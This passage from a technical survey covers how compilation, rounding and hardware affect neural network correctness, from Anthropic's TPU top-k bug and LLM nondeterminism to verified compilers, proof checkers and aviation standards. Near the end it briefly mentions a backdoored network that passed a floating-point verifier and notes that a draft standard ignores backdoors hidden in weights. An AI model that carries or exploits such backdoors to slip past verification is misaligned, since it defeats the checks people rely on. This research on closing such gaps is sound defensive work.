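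Ge, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* that a disagreement between compiled and uncompiled runs doesn't alone show which one is wrong. A strict tolerance for differences raises false alarms about rounding, while a loose one can hide real bugs.

### Anthropic's missing token

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, describes in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) how a permitted change of precision led engineers to discover a miscompilation. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. At a setting called temperature zero, the software should always pick the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it draws at random from the most probable tokens.

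Anthropic ran Claude on several types of chip, including Google's TPUs, which use a compiler called XLA. In December 2024, its engineers found that the TPU version occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. They added a workaround for that case.

The cause was a mismatch in precision. Claude calculated its probabilities in bfloat16, but part of the TPU natively uses 32-bit numbers. By default, XLA may convert operations to 32 bits when this is faster, and it converted some of the relevant operations but not others. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4003 and 0.4001. These are equal after rounding to bfloat16 but different in 32-bit arithmetic, so two operations can rank the tokens differently. In Claude's case, such differences sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. XLA behaved as documented, so this was not a miscompilation, but users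 got plainly wrong results.

In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed new token-selection code that dealt with the mismatch. Its engineers thought they had fixed the underlying problem, so they removed the December workaround. The removal exposed a second bug, in an operation called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the k most probable tokens. The operation is allowed to make mistakes about the least probable tokens on its list, which rarely matter. But for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), the compiled version returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

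The second bug was a miscompilation. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, but on TPUs its behaviour changed depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Durán's rerun test would have misled here, because the systematic fault looked random to anyone who could see only the prompt and the answer.

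Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected its Haiku 3.5 model and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the bug. The engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. They also switched to an exact version of top-k and moved more operations to 32-bit arithmetic, which slightly reduced efficiency.

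Complaints from users prompted the investigation. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token in the middle of an answer need not change the final score. The scores were also noisy. Two unrelated faults made the problem harder to diagnose. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, and the other occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

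This is the company's own account, and it gives no rate for the compiler bug. It does show that a miscompilation can affect a major language model, pass the developer's usual checks and remain in use for more than a week.

### How common are compiler bugs?

Li and colleagues examined 296 problems that PyTorch's developers had labelled high priority in the year to April 2025. Of these, 138 concerned PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile. In 57 cases, or 19% of the 296, the compiler produced a model that gave wrong outputs without any error message. One such bug stopped the language model OLMo from training properly.

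Crashes are more common in a study of the front end alone. In *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 123 bugs from PyTorch issues in the year to June 2025 and found 88 crashes, 28 cases of silently inconsistent results and 7 timeouts. The true share of silent bugs may be higher, because a user who gets a plausible wrong answer may not notice or report it.

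Researchers also search for bugs by fuzzing, which means automatically generating many test programs and checking for failures. Li and colleagues ran five fuzzers on versions of PyTorch that contained 77 known silent bugs. Together, the fuzzers found only 26 of them, and none of the 15 that arose while the compiler was building the graph, partly because the test programs rarely used the Python features that trigger these bugs. Finding no bugs by fuzzing is therefore modest evidence that a compiler is correct.

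Newer tools are designed to cover gaps left by earlier ones. Li and colleagues used a language model to alter existing tests in ways that resembled past bugs, and found 23 new silent errors, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed. Yuan and colleagues used a similar approach on a more recent version of PyTorch and found 23 new front-end bugs, 15 of which were confirmed.

Some compiler bugs appear only when compiled code is reused. Compilers save code to avoid repeating work, and they check certain conditions before using it again. Ge and colleagues describe a case in which these checks were incomplete. A program first added 6 and 3 and correctly returned 9. It then called a different function to multiply the same numbers, but PyTorch reused the code for addition and returned 9 instead of 18. In another reported case, a compiled model kept using its old weights after the user had loaded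 new ones. A certificate for the new weights would not apply to the network that was running.

A test that runs each function once in a fresh process would miss both faults. Ge and colleagues therefore built a tool that tries sequences of calls and compares three results: one without compilation, one from a fresh compiler and one from a compiler that has kept its work from earlier calls. They found 117 bugs across PyTorch, JAX, TensorFlow and MindSpore, of which 35 depended on earlier calls. They submitted 39 reports, and developers confirmed 35 of them.

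These numbers are not failure rates, because a bug may affect millions of outputs or none, and researchers deliberately test unusual uses of the software. Many of the silent bugs that Li and colleagues studied required extreme values, rare settings or arrays that shared memory. A digit classifier that multiplies, adds and always receives inputs of the same shape would avoid most of them. Its owner can also compile it once and keep that version. A language model service that often changes its code, weights and batch sizes encounters many more of the conditions in which such bugs appear.

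These studies give good reason not to assume that neural network compilers are correct in general, but they don't show that a typical compiled network is unreliable. To judge a particular network, an engineer needs evidence about the operations it uses, such as a proof or a check of its compilation, which a general count of bugs doesn't provide.

### Answers that depend on other people's requests

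A language model can give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, even without a bug. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces this mainly to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the fastest kernel depends on how many there are. With a large batch, each processor core can compute the full sums for its own share of the outputs. With a small batch, several cores may split a single sum and combine their subtotals. The order of addition for one user's request can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

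The lab sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, but each later token depends on the text before it, so the answers could then drift further apart.

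Near-ties matter more in text generation than in image classification because a long answer contains many decisions. Suppose each token has a 0.06% chance of changing, the highest rate that Chen and colleagues measured for whole images in their unmodified classifiers. If tokens changed independently, a 1,000-token answer would have about a 45% chance of containing at least one change.

Changing the number format has a similar effect. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran language models on the same hardware in two 16-bit formats, bfloat16 and FP16. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text, depending on the model and the task. In one experiment, 59 of 100 answers differed, and in 30 of those the two highest-scoring tokens were exactly tied in bfloat16 where the answers first differed.

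When a change of format changes a model's text, the new text is often just as good. On a set of programming problems, one model produced identical text in the two formats only 26% of the time, but its programs had the same outcome, pass or fail, 98% of the time. The same model was less consistent on school mathematics, where changing the format turned a right final answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, for 19% of the problems. For such a task, the choice of format matters to anyone relying on a single answer, even if the average score barely changes.

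Higher precision reduces the problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found much less variation with 32-bit arithmetic than with bfloat16. Du and colleagues tried a remedy that takes less computation, recalculating only the last layer in 32 bits when the two leading tokens had very close scores. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical answers by 22 to 36 percentage points and added less than 4% to the running time. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more, where errors from earlier layers dominated.

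Thinking Machines Lab instead wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, a server took 42 seconds with an improved version of these kernels and 26 seconds with the standard ones. The fixed order doesn't make answers correct, but it lets an engineer investigating a wrong answer reproduce it, which Anthropic's engineers often could not do.

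## Can a compiler be proved correct, or each compilation checked?

Reproducing a wrong answer helps an engineer find a miscompilation after it has happened. To rule one out in advance, she can use a compiler proved correct for every program or check each compiled program against its source.

### What a compiler theorem covers

CompCert is a compiler for C, a language engineers use to write much safety-critical software. Its developers used the Rocq proof checker to prove that if CompCert turns a source program into assembly code without reporting an error, the observable behaviour of that code "improves on one of the allowed observable behaviors" of the source.

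Observable behaviour consists mainly of the program's inputs and outputs and whether it finishes normally. It excludes running time and memory use, so a correctly compiled network could still produce its output too late. Where the C standard allows several behaviours, such as evaluating a function's arguments in different orders, the compiler may choose any of them. If the program does something the standard leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, the theorem does not cover what happens afterwards. The theorem also allows the compiler to reject programs, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it.

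CompCert translates a program in 15 passes through 8 intermediate languages, and each pass has its own proof. To show that a pass compiles a + b correctly, the proof assumes that the pass compiles a and b correctly and then shows that it also handles the addition correctly. Together, the 15 proofs establish that the assembly code behaves as the C code specifies. If someone has proved that the digit classifier's C code multiplies every pixel by the right weight, then the assembly code does too.

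About 90% of CompCert's algorithms have proofs, including all its optimisations. The unproved parts include some early simplifications of the source, and the assembling and linking that produce the final file. The developers could not state a theorem about the preprocessor, which expands abbreviations in the source, because it has no mathematical specification. A user must also trust Rocq, the formal descriptions of C and of the chip's instructions, and the tools that turned CompCert's own source into a running program. Thompson's hidden alteration could in principle survive in those tools.

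### What random testing found

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested how much the proof achieves. They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and checked whether the results differed.

In one three-year study, researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. In GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers, 11 of the wrong-code bugs occurred even with optimisation turned off.

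CompCert's bugs were outside the part that its proof covers. Six wrong-code bugs were in the unproved front end, which reads the source. One of them made a program treat −1 as greater than 1, because CompCert compared them as unsigned numbers, in which −1 becomes a very large positive value. Two other bugs came from the formal description of PowerPC chips, which did not limit a number in an instruction to the 16 bits available for it. The proof was therefore valid for a slightly different chip from the real one. The assembler rejected the code affected by these two bugs, so no wrong program ran.

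Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's proved optimisation passes in about six years of processor time, although it found such bugs in every other compiler it tested. This is strong evidence that the proof prevents a kind of error that ordinary development does not. The evidence does not extend to neural networks' arithmetic, because Csmith did not yet generate floating-point code.

The researchers never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a test program. That supports Nicely's advice to repeat a computation with different tools, at least for integer programs with one right answer. For a neural network, two correct compilers can give scores that differ in the last digits.

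### The price of preserving every rounding

*Verified Compilation and Optimization of Floating-Point Programs in CakeML* (Becker, Rabe and colleagues, 2022) explains that CompCert strictly follows the IEEE 754 standard, so it makes only a few cautious optimisations to floating-point code. For example, it cannot replace x × (x × (x × x)) with (x × x) × (x × x). The second version can reuse x × x, so it needs two multiplications instead of three, but it may round differently.

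Floating-point optimisations that leave every result unchanged are easier to justify. *LifeJacket* (2016) describes a tool that automatically proves such LLVM optimisations correct, whereas CompCert's developers write their proofs in Rocq.

A strict compiler cannot regroup a long sum to make it faster, because the new grouping may change the rounding. Adding the digit classifier's 64 products one after another takes 63 steps. A processor with eight adders could form eight subtotals in 7 steps and combine them in 3 more. CompCert also lacks loop optimisations, and its developers report that its code is slower for matrix calculations.

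A strict compiler cannot choose the fast order itself, but a programmer can write the eight subtotals into the source, and the compiler must then keep them. With the balanced order that Yang, Deng and colleagues built into Triton, most of their test programs ran within 10% of full speed, which suggests that a fixed order need not slow programs much. But somebody then has to choose a good order for each chip, which a compiler would normally do.

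### A theorem with an error bound

Becker and colleagues relaxed the theorem instead. Their compiler, RealCake, extends CakeML, a verified compiler for a version of the language Standard ML. A programmer marks the code that the compiler may rearrange, and states the range of each input and the largest acceptable error. RealCake then tries to prove that the compiled program's result is within that error of the result the original program would give in exact real arithmetic.

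One of their examples is a controller for a jet engine. It takes two numbers, one between 0 and 5 and the other between −20 and 5, and the permitted error is 1/32. RealCake proved that for every such pair of inputs, the machine code prints a number w with

|w − r| ≤ 1/32,

where r is the exact value of the original formula.

RealCake's proof combines two results. The first is that the optimiser made only permitted changes, each valid in exact arithmetic. The second is a bound on the optimised code's rounding error, and calculating it requires the input ranges because larger numbers have larger rounding errors. If the bound exceeds the permitted error, the programmer gets no theorem, so RealCake has to check each program separately.

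A theorem of this kind could supply the error term that a robustness certificate needs. Suppose someone proved that each score the compiled digit classifier computes is within 1/32 of its exact value throughout the certified region. Rounding and compilation together could then change the lead of "seven" over a rival by at most 1/16, or 0.0625. In the earlier example, a lead of 0.1 remained after the worst change to the pixels, so the certificate would still hold for the compiled classifier.

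Becker and colleagues tested RealCake on 51 small numerical programs without loops or conditional steps. Automatically bounding rounding errors through loops and conditionals remains an open problem. An engineer could avoid loops by writing out the digit classifier's scores as one long formula with 640 multiplications, but this would be impractical for a large network. ReLU is a conditional step because it treats positive and negative numbers differently.

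Allowing the compiler to change rounding made these programs only 3% faster on average, and 16% at most. A separate optimisation, which moves constants out of code that runs repeatedly, improved performance by 83% on average. The small gain from rearranging arithmetic is weak evidence about neural networks, because these programs contain no long sums to divide among many adders.

RealCake's users still have to trust the formal description of the chip's instructions and HOL4, the proof checker behind CakeML. The theorem does not rule out the program stopping early if it runs out of memory, and it does not apply to inputs outside the stated ranges.

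### Checking one compilation at a time

A proof about a whole compiler may need repair whenever its developers change the compiler. Translation validation avoids this by checking individual compilations instead. *Towards Verified Compilation of Floating-point Optimization in Scientific Computing Programs* (Tekriwal and Sarracino, 2025) describes a version in which the optimiser produces a proof for each change it makes. A checker, which researchers verify once, then accepts or rejects the proof. Bugs in the optimiser cannot get a wrong change accepted, because a wrong change has no valid proof.

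So far they have proved one rewrite, which replaces the separate multiplication and addition in a × b + c with a single fused multiply-add. The two versions can still give different results. In 32-bit arithmetic, let a and b both be 1 + 2⁻¹² and let c be −(1 + 2⁻¹¹). The exact product of a and b is 1 + 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻²⁴. A separate multiplication rounds away the last term, so adding c gives 0. The fused instruction keeps the term and returns 2⁻²⁴, the exact answer.

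Tekriwal and Sarracino therefore count the rewrite as correct if the two results differ by no more than a rounding bound. They proved in Rocq that it meets this standard for 64-bit floating-point numbers, assuming every value stays finite. They wrote the proof for LLVM's intermediate language, so it does not depend on the source language. But they selected the code and matched its variables by hand, and the program has only two operations.

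### One tensor rewrite, step by step

The same method can check a change to whole arrays. Suppose the digit images store brightness from 0 to 16, and the inference code divides every pixel by 16 before the classifier uses it. A compiler can avoid these divisions by dividing the weights once and storing the results as a new array V. Let Xₖⱼ be pixel j of image k. A validator could check the change as follows:

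1. *Match the arrays.* Both versions take images of 64 pixels and return ten scores for each image.
2. *Write a formula for one score.* The original version computes Σⱼ (Xₖⱼ/16) × Wᵢⱼ + bᵢ, and the new version computes Σⱼ Xₖⱼ × Vᵢⱼ + bᵢ.
3. *Check the stored numbers.* Using exact fractions, the validator confirms that Vᵢⱼ equals Wᵢⱼ/16 for all 640 weights.
4. *Compare the formulas.* Since (x/16) × w = x × (w/16), the two sums agree term by term. This holds for any digit i and any image k, so it covers batches of every size.
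5. *Compare the rounding.* The validator works out how far the two versions can differ on a floating-point machine.

The last step is easy because 16 is a power of two. Dividing a binary floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent, so the division is exact unless the result is extremely close to zero. Both versions then round the same products, and they return identical bits if they add the products in the same order.

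Many image formats store brightness from 0 to 255 instead, and dividing by 255 does need rounding. Step 3 must then accept weights that are correctly rounded rather than exact. In either version, each product goes through one division, one multiplication and at most 64 additions, so it accumulates up to 66 rounding factors. If the absolute values of the numbers summed to give a score add up to 50, the standard bound on each version's error is about 0.0002, so the two versions' scores can differ by at most about 0.0004.

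If the compiler had divided the offset bᵢ by 16 as well, step 4 would fail. Tests might miss this error in a network with small offsets, because few predictions would change. A validator can also fail to verify a correct change because it lacks the right algebraic rule. The engineer can then keep the original version.

She still has to trust the validator and its definition of each operation. She also has to trust every step after the graph, since a correct graph can still be compiled into a faulty kernel.

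### Kernels and several chips

To check a GPU kernel, the validator must know which thread handles which numbers. Suppose eight threads share the classifier's 64 products, numbered 0 to 63, and thread t takes products t, t + 8, t + 16 and so on. Every number from 0 to 63 equals t + 8s for exactly one pair of integers t and s from 0 to 7. The kernel therefore uses each product exactly once, and its total is correct in exact arithmetic. The total may differ in floating-point arithmetic, so the validator again needs a rounding bound that holds for any order of addition. The validator must also show that no thread reads a subtotal before another has finished writing it.

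An engineer who splits the classifier between two chips can reason the same way. Each chip handles 32 pixels, and the chips then add their partial scores. In exact arithmetic, the split doesn't change the final scores as long as only one chip adds the offset bᵢ. If both do, each score is too high by bᵢ.

Checks in exact arithmetic are well suited to catching mistakes such as adding an offset twice or leaving out a product. The same formula covers one image or a thousand, whereas a test covers only the sizes someone tried. But these checks cannot show that a language model will choose the same token on one chip as on two, because rounding could still decide between tokens with nearly equal scores.

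### One graph for running and proving

These checks compare two versions of a network, but they don't show that the certificate applies to either one. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that most verifiers examine a translation of the trained network into ONNX, so the proof applies to the translation. George and colleagues designed TorchLean to use a single graph for execution and proof. Every operation in the graph has a mathematical definition, which Lean can apply to exact real numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals.

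In this arrangement, the dimensions of an array are part of its type, so Lean rejects a program that tries to combine arrays whose dimensions don't fit before the network ever runs. Ordinary frameworks sometimes stretch an array along the wrong dimension to make it fit, then return a plausible but wrong result.

TorchLean also covers some rewrites used in language models. Attention, the operation a model uses to combine information from different tokens, takes a lot of memory to calculate directly, so FlashAttention calculates it in blocks. George and colleagues proved that this kind of blockwise calculation matches the definition of attention, but their proof is about the mathematical specification. They describe the GPU kernels as "treated as runtime interfaces, not as silently verified code". The conditions they declare for each kernel include its memory layout, rounding mode and order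 of addition.

They also wrote a version of 32-bit arithmetic inside Lean that follows the standard bit by bit. For its core operations, they proved that it agrees with their mathematical model of rounding whenever the results are finite. The proofs do not show that any particular chip agrees. One stage of preparing a small controller took about 1,212 seconds with this arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times longer than the 0.015 seconds it took in ordinary Python. The Lean version is therefore more useful as a reference for testing fast kernels than for running large networks.

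TorchLean's certificates for image classifiers cover small networks, namely the digit classifier and those in a set of MNIST benchmark problems. George and colleagues also built example language models in TorchLean. These examples show that Lean can define and run such models, but they do not certify the models' answers. For the MNIST problems, a Python program converts the ONNX files before Lean reads them. If the program made a mistake, Lean could correctly check a certificate for the wrong network.

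### Taking the verifier out of the trusted base

Lean checks the bounds that external solvers find, and other researchers have built similar checkers for Marabou's proofs. Komendantskaya (2025) explains in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* that directly verifying a mature neural network verifier would be nearly infeasible because of its size.

Marabou's proofs rely on Farkas' lemma, which states that if a finite set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1. Anyone given the weights can therefore verify that the inequalities have no solution by computing the sum.

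Take a tiny network that computes 2 × max(0, x) − x, and the claim that its output is below 2 whenever x is between −1 and 1.5. A counterexample would need an output of at least 2. The proof considers the two ways in which the ReLU can behave:

- If x ≥ 0, the output is x, so a counterexample needs x ≥ 2. But the input range gives −x ≥ −1.5, and adding the two gives 0 ≥ 0.5.
- If x ≤ 0, the output is −x, so a counterexample needs −x ≥ 2. But the input range gives x ≥ −1, and adding the two gives 0 ≥ 1.

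Neither case is possible, so the claim is true. For a larger network, the proof is a tree of such cases with a set of weights at the end of each branch. The checker must confirm that the tree covers every case and that the sums are contradictions. This check does not depend on how Marabou found them.

A checker that uses floating-point arithmetic may treat a rounding error as a contradiction, since a sum that should be 0 ≥ 0 could come out as 0 ≥ 10⁻¹⁷. The Imandra checker avoids this error, and its proof is about the same code that runs. Komendantskaya calls it the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

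Exact checkers can be too slow to use directly. *Dandelion* (2022) describes a checker for approximations of elementary functions, such as the exponentials in many activation functions. The checker calculates with exact fractions, which grew so large that one multiplication inside HOL4 could take six hours. The developers therefore used CakeML to produce a much faster program, with a proof that it does the same calculation. They did not verify the code that reads the certificate from a file, so an error there could make the program check a different claim from the one in the file.

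If every "true" answer had to come with a proof that an exact checker accepted, Zombori and colleagues' backdoored network could not have passed verification, because MIPVerify's answer was false in exact arithmetic and a false claim has no valid proof. But this check would not catch the problem with the neuron with 512 ones, because the claim about its exact output is true and a correct checker should accept the proof. With a verified checker, we no longer have to trust the verifier, but we still have to trust that the network was translated correctly into inequalities and that no difference between the theoretical model and the deployed one invalidates the result.

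### From the network to the whole program

Users usually care about a larger system, such as a car that has to stay on the road. Komendantskaya uses "proof-carrying neuro-symbolic code" for programs that combine a network with ordinary code and come with a proof about the whole. The proof has three parts:

- The network has some property, which a verifier can prove.
- Any network with that property behaves correctly once the program has prepared its inputs and interpreted its outputs.
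- Any program that uses such a component meets the overall requirement.

The second part covers mistakes that a robustness certificate misses, such as wrongly scaled inputs or pixels in the wrong order.

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, give an example with a car in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit at each step, and the car's position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. A network reads the latest two sensor values, s₁ and s₀, and returns a change in velocity c. The researchers require that

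|c + 2s₁ − s₀| < 1.25, whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25.

This is enough to keep the car within 3 units of the centre of the road. If its last two true positions were p₁ and p₀, the equations of motion give its next position as

p₂ = 2p₁ − p₀ + c + (change in wind).

Replacing the readings with the true positions adds at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 to the limit of 1.25, and the wind adds at most 1. So p₂ is less than 3 units from the centre, the next reading is within 3.25, and the argument applies again. If the car starts safely, it stays on the road forever, although the verifier has examined only one step of the network.

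Daggitt and colleagues wrote the network's requirement in a language called Vehicle, which translates it for both verifiers and proof checkers. They completed the car proof in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. They also used Rocq to prove the safety of a medical device that changes continuously over time. They believe this is the first such result in a general-purpose proof checker. In earlier similar work, researchers had joined the two halves of the proof on paper.

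The joined proof is no more reliable than the verifier's result about the network. Komendantskaya suggests building certified checkers into languages such as Vehicle, so that this result also comes with a checked proof. The model of the car and the wind must also match reality, which no proof checker can establish.

Vehicle describes networks with real numbers, so the car's proof has the same gap as any other certificate for a theoretical model. If rounding or compilation can change c by up to e, the car could end up as far as 3 + e from the centre, and the next reading might fall outside the range the verifier covered. An engineer can repair the argument by using the verifier to prove a limit of 1.25 − e instead of 1.25. But she first needs a value for e, which must come from a rounding bound for the compiled network and is valid only while the chip calculates correctly.

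## How close has anyone come to a fully verified system?

A chip can give wrong results because of a design flaw, which affects every copy, or a defect in one copy. Proofs can rule out design flaws because a design is a mathematical description that exists before anyone manufactures the chip.

### Proofs about chip designs

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, the mathematician who recommended repeating computations on different machines, traced an error in his own results to Intel's Pentium processor. The chip computed a quotient a few bits at a time and looked up each step in a table. Five entries that should have been 2 were 0, so dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel estimated that only one in nine billion random divisions would go wrong, but it eventually offered to replace the chips and set aside $475 million.

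Random tests were unlikely to hit such a rare error. Intel could not have tested every case either, because there are 2⁶⁴ pairs of 32-bit numbers, and a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years. So chip makers turned to proof. Researchers used the ACL2 proof checker to show that the division routine in AMD's K5 processor rounds correctly, and Intel's engineers later replaced much of the testing of the Core i7's arithmetic units with formal verification. These proofs support the assumption that each operation rounds correctly, which the any-order rounding bound relies on. But they cover particular units of particular chips, and users usually cannot inspect the proofs.

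Another processor, VIPER, led to a dispute over what such a proof covers. Researchers at Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment designed it in the 1980s for safety-critical equipment and kept it deliberately simple. Its promoters advertised it as formally proved. Avra Cohn, the Cambridge computer scientist who carried out much of the proof, thought this claimed too much. She had proved that an abstract description of the processor agreed with a more detailed one, but had only partly completed the proof for the next level, which described the chip's main blocks. Charter Technologies, a company that had licensed VIPER, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991 over the ministry's claims about the processor, but went into liquidation before a court could rule on what "proved" meant.

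Cohn explained in 1989 that a hardware proof relates two descriptions of a chip. It cannot establish that the lower-level description matches the physical chip, or that the higher-level one captures what the designers wanted. Fetzer had made a similar point about software. Anyone who calls a chip verified should therefore say which descriptions the proof connects.

### From source program to circuit

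In 2019 Andreas Lööw, Ramana Kumar and colleagues combined the verified CakeML compiler with Silver, a small processor whose design they had also verified. Their theorem links a source program to its machine code and to the processor's design in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. For a word-counting program, they proved that the circuit eventually produces the right count, provided its memory starts with the right contents and the program doesn't run out of memory.

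The researchers ran Silver on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure. The theorem does not cover the tools that turned the Verilog into an FPGA configuration, the FPGA itself, its external memory, or the second processor that handled input and output. Like CompCert's theorem, it puts no limit on how long a program may take to run.

No published work appears to have applied this chain, or a comparable one, to a neural network. Silver has no floating-point instructions, so the network would have to use integers. The digit classifier is a plausible candidate because it needs only 640 multiplications. The chain still lacks a proof that a CakeML program running on the verified processor computes the quantised classifier. Someone would also have to verify a property of that classifier.

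### A helicopter weight estimator

Engineers have taken a real network through a similar series of steps, though the evidence at several of them is weaker. Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so crews rely on a deliberately pessimistic estimate. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates the weight during take-off. The network takes 14 measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, 25 times, half a second apart. One recurrent layer reads this sequence forwards and backwards, and one ordinary layer turns the result into a weight.

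To make the network easier to implement, the engineers first replaced its sigmoid functions with a clamp, which leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, raises lower numbers to 0 and reduces higher ones to 1. This removed the exponentials, which take a lot of computation. It also limited the values inside the network, and the engineers used interval bounds to check that those values would fit the chosen number format. Replacing the sigmoids can reduce accuracy, and the network may then need more training.

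They then rebuilt the network in Scade, a modelling tool for safety-critical software, which generated the C code. They stored the weights in a separate file so that engineers can retrain the network without changing the program. The chip checks this file for corruption at startup. The team compiled the code with CompCert and two other compilers for two ordinary embedded processors, the NXP T1042 and the Texas Instruments TMS570. Some builds used 32-bit floating-point numbers and others used 16-bit integers.

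Eight of the nine builds reproduced the trained model's output bit for bit on the test set of 2,110 samples. The exception was a 32-bit build in which the compiler had used fused multiply-add instructions, and a stricter compiler setting fixed the mismatch. Both CompCert builds with 32-bit numbers matched, as expected, since CompCert preserves every rounding.

Because the outputs match on all 2,110 test samples, the accuracy that the engineers measured on the training computer also holds on the helicopter's chip for those samples. The average error was 1.9% of the maximum take-off weight, against a limit of 3%. If flights resemble the test samples, the match also suggests with about 95% confidence that fewer than 0.15% of inputs would give a different result on the chip, and most of those differences would probably be tiny.

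The tests could not establish that the estimator met some of its requirements. One was that, anywhere in the input range, the estimate should barely change when every input moves by the smallest step the number format allows. Valot and colleagues checked this on samples and calculated a confidence interval, which does not rule out a rare bad input. They also compared the Scade model with the original network by inspection, and could have missed a discrepancy that the test samples did not reveal. The table compares the evidence for the estimator with that for the CakeML chain.

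| Link | CakeML programs on Silver | Weight estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network to source program | No network | Inspection, a qualified code generator and matching outputs |
| Source program to machine code | Proof | Mostly proof for CompCert builds, tests for the others |
| Machine code to chip design | Proof | Assumed |
| Chip design to physical chip | Assumed | Assumed |
| Finishing in time | Not covered | Measured, but without a worst-case limit |

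Proving that the source program matches the network would be easier if the network's file format were precisely defined. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a working group that is writing a version of the ONNX format for safety-related systems. Valot and colleagues find this effort promising but worry that few developers will adopt the new format. They also object that prescribing the algorithm for every operation would prevent engineers from optimising the code for a particular chip.

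### What aviation standards ask for

Aviation authorities can approve software without an unbroken chain of proofs. Under their main software standard, DO-178C, developers write down requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and have the results reviewed. The evidence needed depends on the harm a failure could cause, graded from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). At level C, which Valot and colleagues assumed for the weight estimator, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can affect its result. A supplement lets developers replace some tests with proofs.

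DO-330 covers the tools that developers use. A tool needs qualification if developers rely on its output without checking it separately. Compilers usually don't need it because developers test the compiled program. Scade's code generator is qualified, so the estimator's engineers could skip detailed tests of the C code it produced. Qualification requires the toolmaker to supply requirements, tests and other evidence suited to the tool's role, but not a proof like CompCert's.

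DO-254 calls for similar planning, requirements and verification for custom electronics, including programmed FPGAs. Aircraft makers rarely see the full design of a commercial processor, so they generally rely on the manufacturer's documents, experience from earlier use, and tests of their software on the chip.

All three standards depend heavily on tracing each requirement to the part that implements it. This tracing fails for neural networks. Slides by the committee behind SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describe the low-level design that a machine learns as "not directly traceable to functional needs". For example, no engineer can point to the weight that makes the estimator respond correctly to a heavy fuel load.

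### The draft standard for machine learning

ARP6983 and ED-324 are the American and European names of one planned standard intended to fill this gap. In August 2025 the committee was dealing with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its own guidance as a concept paper in 2024. EASA's notice *Artificial Intelligence* describes a two-year research project to find concrete ways to meet the guidance's objectives.

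According to the committee's slides, the first edition covers only supervised models that stop learning before deployment, and nothing above level C. It also leaves out information security, so an applicant could follow it fully without addressing the risk of a backdoor hidden in the weights.

The slides also say that the standard treats supporting hardware, including graphics processors, as "random hardware", a category suited to parts that fail unpredictably but at a rate engineers can estimate. Evidence about the hardware's design is still necessary because this category does not suit a flaw like the Pentium's, which gives the same wrong answer on every copy of the chip.

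*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) explains the process that both documents set out for moving a trained model to an aircraft. Developers first design, train and test the model. They then write a description that defines every operation and how the operations fit together. The program on the aircraft must preserve the meaning of this description, so that developers do not have to repeat all the earlier tests on the target chip.

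"Meaning" can be more or less strict. Valot, Fabre and colleagues distinguish four levels of description, each adding detail to the one before:

- the mathematical functions
- the number format, including what happens on overflow
- the order of every addition and multiplication, and the method for approximating functions such as exponentials
- the chip's instructions and registers, which together with the previous levels determine every bit of the output

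The last level gives bit-for-bit agreement, as with the weight estimator, but the training software changes often and copying all of its behaviour can take a lot of work. The paper therefore proposes an error budget. Suppose a trained model has an average error of 0.053 and the requirement allows 0.07. If the program on the aircraft never differs from the trained model by more than 0.017, its average error cannot exceed 0.07. Engineers can check this difference without knowing the right answers, because they only compare the program's output with the model's. But they measure it on a finite set of samples, so the guarantee covers only those samples unless a bound on rounding error extends it to all inputs.

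### ACETONE: C code for small networks

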